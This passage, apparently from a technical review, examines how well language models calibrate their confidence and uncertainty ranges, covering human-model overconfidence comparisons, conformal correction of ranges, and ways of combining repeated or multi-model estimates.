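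Most of the shift in how stated confidence compared with token probabilities came from the instruction, and little came from where the answer began. Adding a request for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to remove stated confidence's average lead in AUROC. Researchers can therefore conclude that stated confidence is better or worse than token probabilities because of a choice they may not report. Kim and Kang recommend publishing the full prompt. For a system that judges its own answers, they recommend reading the token probability after the prompt that produced the answer.

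Rankings were more stable when the models chose between lettered options. Changing the text moved the AUROC gap by only 0.043 on average and never changed which method was better. Terranova and colleagues' finding that token probabilities did best on multiple-choice questions is therefore less open to this objection than comparisons based on free-form answers.

### Models and people on the same questions

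A fair comparison of overconfidence in models and people requires giving both the same questions. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, generated 10,000 reasoning questions from facts in Wikidata, a public database. They asked five models for an answer and the probability that it was right. People recruited online each answered ten yes-or-no questions from a subset of 2,000.

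| | Share right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% |
| o1 | 73% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% |

People were overconfident by 4 points, and the models by 22 to 59. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people, so accuracy doesn't explain why they were more overconfident. These models are old, however, and the questions may have been unusually misleading for them. GPT-3.5 did worse than random guessing between yes and no.

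The gap was smallest when both were certain. People who said they were 100% sure were right 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o at that level. People also used the rest of the scale. They put their chance of being right at 50% in about 35% of their answers, and 54% of those answers were right. The models rarely expressed that much doubt. When GPT-4o's confidence fell from 100% to 90%, its accuracy fell by about 26 points. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know little fail to recognise it. But GPT-4o's confidence did fall when it was more likely to be wrong, though by far too little, so it may have been using a very narrow part of the scale.

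Overconfidence was much smaller in Michael and colleagues' tests of 11 models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have done better on its questions. The 9-point gap also depends on how difficult the questions were, because of the hard-easy effect.

Sun and colleagues also found that a model's overconfidence can make its users more overconfident. People could revise their own answer and confidence after seeing a model's answer. Their accuracy rose by about 6 to 7 points, but their overconfidence rose by 4.2 points if they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points if they also saw the model's confidence. Also showing the confidence did not make them significantly more accurate.

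## Correcting and combining estimates after they are given

If changing the prompt doesn't produce good ranges, a user can correct them afterwards. They can use the model's errors on past questions with known answers to work out how much to widen its ranges. Without such questions, they can build ranges from token probabilities or combine several answers to the same question.

### Widening ranges by past errors

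Conformal prediction uses past errors to adjust ranges so that they reach a chosen coverage. Epstein and colleagues applied a simple version, called split conformal prediction, to the Fermi questions in their benchmark. For each past question, they calculated how far the true value $y_i$ lay outside the model's range:

$$s_i = \max(l_i - y_i,\ y_i - u_i).$$

The score is negative if the true value lies inside the range. With $n$ past scores sorted from smallest to largest, the method picks the one with rank

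$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is $q$, the corrected range for a new question runs from $l-q$ to $u+q$.

Suppose a model has answered nine such questions with scores, in powers of ten, of −1, −0.8, −0.5, −0.2, 0, 0.3, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.5. Five of its nine ranges contained the true value. For a target of 90%, $k$ is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so $q$ is the ninth score, 1.5. If the model's next range is $10^4$ to $10^6$, the corrected range is $10^{2.5}$ to $10^{7.5}$. If all nine ranges had been far too wide, $q$ would have been negative and the correction would have narrowed the new range.

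The method works because the new question's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the nine old scores. One time in ten it ranks last, and the correct answer falls outside the corrected range. This argument requires no assumption about why the model makes errors or what its distribution looks like.

The method needs enough past errors. With only eight and a 90% target, the formula uses the ninth-ranked score, which doesn't exist, so only an infinite range would keep the guarantee. A 95% target needs at least 19 past errors, and a 99% target needs at least 99. The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of past errors the user might have collected. With nine past errors, about one set in seven has errors so small that the resulting ranges have a true coverage below 80%. With 99, the true coverage is typically within about three points of 90%.

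### Corrected ranges in two benchmarks

The correction brought all three of Epstein and colleagues' main models close to their nominal levels. It also improved their interval scores, where lower is better:

| Nominal level | Claude 3.5 Haiku, written | Corrected | GPT-4o mini, written | Corrected | Grok, written | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.0 | 21.6 | 27.9 | 20.8 | 28.9 | 23.3 |
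| 95% | 63.7 | 43.6 | 55.6 | 42.7 | 59.3 | 42.6 |
| 99% | 321.9 | 122.2 | 237.6 | 109.0 | 318.6 | 125.3 |

The score improved by an average of 25% at the 90% level, 28% at the 95% level and 59% at the 99% level. The paper's abstract gives 54%, which matches only GPT-4o mini at the 99% level. The gain is largest at the 99% level because the penalty for a miss is ten times as steep as at the 90% level. The score also penalises width, so the wider ranges reduced the penalty for misses by more than they increased the penalty for width.

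Hobor and colleagues corrected 95% ranges that had contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Their questions had answers on very different scales, from percentages to salaries, so they divided each error by the width of the model's range. With $m$ as the best estimate, the score and the corrected range are

$$s_i = \frac{|y_i - m_i|}{u_i - l_i}, \qquad m \pm q\,(u-l).$$

Coverage rose to nearly 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset. The values of $q$ were typically between 2 and 5. The formula adds $q$ full widths on each side of the estimate, so these values make the ranges four to ten times as wide, not two to five times as Hobor and colleagues describe. If a model estimates 40% with a range of 38% to 42% and $q$ is 3, the corrected range is 28% to 52%, six times as wide. Hobor and colleagues report no interval scores for the corrected ranges, so it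 is unclear how many were still narrow enough to be useful.

They used 30% of the answers in each group to measure errors, which gave them at most 30 errors per group. With 30 errors and a 95% target, $k$ is also 30, so the largest error alone determines the correction, and one very wrong answer can widen every range in the group. They recommend at least 15 past errors, but that is too few to guarantee 95% coverage, because using the largest of 15 errors gives an average coverage of 15/16, or about 94%.

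Adding the same amount to every range treats all questions as equally uncertain. Multiplying every range's width by the same factor keeps the model's distinctions between easy and hard questions. This is better if the model's ranges are wider where its errors are larger, as Vivalt found for forecasts of economics experiments.

We can learn little about a model itself from its coverage after correction. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that conformal methods are wrapped around a predictor and don't test whether it can give calibrated ranges by itself. Even a model that answered every question with the same number would reach the target coverage after correction, though its ranges would be very wide.

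### When past errors are a poor guide

The guarantee requires past and new questions to be exchangeable, so that their order carries no information. Randomly splitting one set of questions satisfies this condition, but forecasters can't do that because they have to correct tomorrow's ranges with yesterday's errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) gives the example of someone who measures errors during a long mild period and then has to forecast temperatures just after a heat spike. Forecasting errors also tend to share causes. If nine past questions were all about one election, a single surprise could have caused all nine errors.

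Language models may also remember the answers to past questions. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models about events on Manifold Markets, a play-money forecasting site. All 11 models that could be compared were more accurate on questions resolved before their training cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was right on 70% of the earlier questions and 44% of the later ones. These were yes-or-no questions, but memory would affect ranges too. A model's errors are too small on questions it partly remembers, so ranges corrected using those errors will be too narrow for real forecasts.

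Changing the model or its settings can also invalidate the correction. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models, changing their sampling temperature or the numerical precision of their weights after measuring the errors. Tests that kept the settings fixed substantially overstated how reliable the models were after such changes. The usual remedy is to measure the errors again, as *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) recommends for updated agents. In forecasting, however, a new model often has a later training cutoff, so its training data may include the answers to the old questions. The user then has to wait for new questions to resolve.

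If the new questions differ from the old ones in a recognisable way, the user can give more weight to errors on similar past questions. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) does this by comparing the meaning of the prompts. This method can't help much when none of the past questions are similar to the new ones.

Even with exchangeable questions, the guarantee applies only to the average over all of them. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, 99% coverage on the easy ones and 81% on the hard ones meets a 90% target. Correcting each kind separately, as Hobor and colleagues did for each dataset, can fix this, but it requires enough past errors of each kind. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that instead learns a correction that varies with the prompt. In tests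 on the factual accuracy of text, the method made coverage more even across prompts while keeping the overall guarantee.

### Token probabilities and repeated answers

Token probabilities can provide wider ranges without data on past errors. In Epstein and colleagues' tests, using them raised GPT-4o mini's coverage at the 90% level from 63% to 85%. The conformal correction still had much better (lower) interval scores. It scored 20.8 at the 90% level and 109.0 at the 99% level, compared with 33.3 and 191.0 for token probabilities.

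Epstein and colleagues present the method as needing no past questions. But they also describe adjusting the probabilities with a temperature $T$ chosen on their training questions,

$$p_T(v) \propto p(v)^{1/T},$$

which does require known answers. A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities out. If a model gives three exponents probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, the first two are enough for a 90% range. With $T = 2$, the probabilities become about 59%, 26% and 15%, and the range needs all three.

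Another limitation is that only one of the three main models, GPT-4o mini, gave access to enough token probabilities for the method. Other models' token probabilities may also be too extreme to give useful ranges. *Depth or Description?* (2026) used token probabilities as inputs to a decision system, and 94.7% of those from a Gemma model were below 1% or above 99%.

Epstein and colleagues also propose a method that uses only the ranges a model writes. The user asks the same question many times, then takes the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds. They prove that this recovers the correct 90% range if, as they theorize, the model uses a random slice of its distribution each time. For example, if each slice contains 65% of the distribution, the lower bounds are spread evenly between the full distribution's 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles. The 5th percentile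 of the lower bounds is then at 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5, which is the 5th percentile of the full distribution.

They did not test this method, and the evidence for the slice theory is weak. If a model gives almost the same range every time, the percentiles will barely differ from a single answer. The method also needs at least 20 answers per question for a 90% range and about 200 for a 99% range, because it depends on the rarest bounds.

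### Averaging, uniting and revising ranges

Bahaj and colleagues tried simpler ways of combining GPT-4o mini's ranges. They averaged the bounds of three ranges, or took the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. They also showed the model the three ranges, described as answers from a group of people, and asked it to choose the most likely one and propose a better one. The table shows coverage averaged over requested levels from 60% to 95%.

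| Method | Finance | Medical | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single range | 18.3% | 60.3% | 68.0% |
| Average of three | 18.7% | 56.5% | 65.2% |
| Average of three, narrow ranges weighted more | 17.0% | 51.1% | 46.7% |
| Union of three | 33.9% | 70.6% | 76.1% |
| Union of nine, from mixed levels | 55.0% | 81.8% | 84.6% |
| Model's choice from three | 18.1% | 60.6% | 67.5% |
| Model's new range after seeing three | 14.9% | 51.0% | 58.9% |

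Averaging can lower coverage because one range far from the true value can pull the average away from it. If the true value is 10 and the ranges are 8 to 12, 9 to 13 and 90 to 110, two of the three contain it, but the average, about 36 to 45, does not. Taking the median of each bound would give 9 to 13. Giving narrow ranges more weight lowered coverage most on MMLU, perhaps because a model that has miscalculated an exact answer often gives a very narrow range around it.

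Uniting ranges can only widen them, so the higher coverage was expected. Bahaj and colleagues did not report interval scores, which would have shown whether the extra width was worthwhile. The user also has to choose how many ranges to combine, and without past errors cannot know whether three, nine or thirty would give 90% coverage.

The model's own revisions lowered coverage by 3 points on the finance questions and by 9 on the other two sets. The model may have treated three similar answers as independent confirmation and narrowed its range, as GPT-4 and Claude 2 did after seeing a crowd median that fell within their own ranges. Comparing the range widths before and after revision would test this.

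In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to predict how well four algorithms would perform on 13 datasets, and averaged the ranges over three phrasings of the question. The averaged ranges contained the true result only 15.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 39.4%, compared with 36.5% for ranges drawn at random. The models' ranges were not especially narrow, so many must have been in the wrong place, and averaging over phrasings did not correct this.

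When past errors are available, it makes sense to combine the ranges first and then correct the result. Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, did this with three models that rated texts. Even if each model's ranges have 90% coverage, their union is usually too wide and their intersection too narrow. Liu therefore took a weighted average of the bounds and widened the resulting range using errors from a separate tenth of the data.

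### Averaging over question orders

Averaging also works on estimates that depend on the order of the questions. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* reports one analysis in which asking for the likelihoods first raised GPT-4o's median prior but slightly lowered Claude's, and another in which both shifts went the other way. No fixed correction would therefore work, but a user can ask in both orders, in separate conversations, and average the answers.

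How much this helps follows from an identity that Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, apply to forecasts. For $B$ answers $x_b$ with average $\bar{x}$ and a true value $y$,

$$(\bar{x}-y)^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(x_b-y)^2 - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(x_b-\bar{x})^2.$$

Averaging removes the part of the squared error that comes from disagreement between the answers. Suppose the hospital's model gives an average lower bound of 43 patients when asked for its best estimate first and 38 when asked for the lower bound first, and the correct bound is 35. The squared errors are 64 and 9, with a mean of 36.5. The average of the two bounds is 40.5, which has a squared error of 30.25, so averaging removes the 6.25 due to disagreement. The remaining error comes from both bounds being too high. Using only the answers from asking for the lower bound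 first would have been more accurate, but the hospital couldn't have known that without past data.

With more than two quantities, the choice of orders matters. Yuan and Yuan (2026) studied this for the order of options in multiple-choice questions in *Rotation Is Not Enough*. The usual method rotates the list so each option appears once in every position. For a best estimate (B), a lower bound (L) and an upper bound (U), the rotations are BLU, LUB and UBL. Each quantity takes every position once, but B comes before L in two of the three orders, as does L before U and U before B. If the order within a pair affects the answers, averaging over the rotations does not fully remove the effect. Adding the three reversed orders removes the imbalance. A single order and its reverse also balance the pairs and need only two calls, but the same quantity is in the middle both times.

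Yuan and Yuan tested sets of six orders on questions with six options. After averaging answers over rotations, 13.5% of the variance due to order remained for Qwen3.8-27B and 11.1% for Gemma-4-31B. With sets of orders that were also balanced under reversal and for which options appeared next to each other, 5.2% and 6.6% remained. Averaging over these balanced sets raised accuracy from 64.0% to 69.6% for Qwen and from 69.8% to 76.5% for Gemma, but rotations achieved most of that gain. Yuan and Yuan did not test numerical estimates, for which the effect could be larger or smaller.

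More consistent answers are not necessarily more accurate. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that averaging an order with its reverse mainly makes a model change its answer less often, partly because the model repeatedly chooses the same wrong option.

### Errors that all the answers share

Repeating a question removes random variation but not a bias that affects every answer. If a number in the prompt raises each estimate by ten patients, the average of a thousand estimates is also ten patients too high. For $n$ answers with the same bias $\beta$, the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the expected squared error of the average is

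$$\beta^2 + \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Only the last term shrinks as $n$ grows.

Combining estimates from different models has limited benefit because the models often make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, averaging three models reduces the variance by only 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent. All three models also overestimated the probability that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points, so their average was about 11 points too high.

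The 0.77 overstates how similar the models' mistakes are, because an outcome that surprises everyone adds to all their errors. But the shared upward bias doesn't depend on this.

Combinations of different models can still do better than repeated samples from one. Aitchison and colleagues tried all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, using 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. The best team had two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model by itself, but leaving it out lowered the score the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, since their forecasts were similar. These differences are uncertain because Aitchison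 and colleagues chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, and gave no confidence intervals.

Douven's results are a reason to be cautious about plain averaging. On 94 questions that resolved after all 15 models' training cutoffs, the average forecast had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median forecast 0.343. Both are worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. The models could not search for news, and their average forecast was no better than chance at ranking events by likelihood.

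Weights learned from 160 earlier questions improved the Brier score to 0.241. The largest weights tended to go to models whose errors differed most from the others', not to the most accurate ones, and nine of the 15 models got negative weights. The weighted average also ranked events better than the plain average, with an AUROC of 0.63 compared with 0.50. But most of the gain in the Brier score may only reflect less extreme forecasts, because answering 50% to every question would have achieved 0.063 of the 0.072 improvement.
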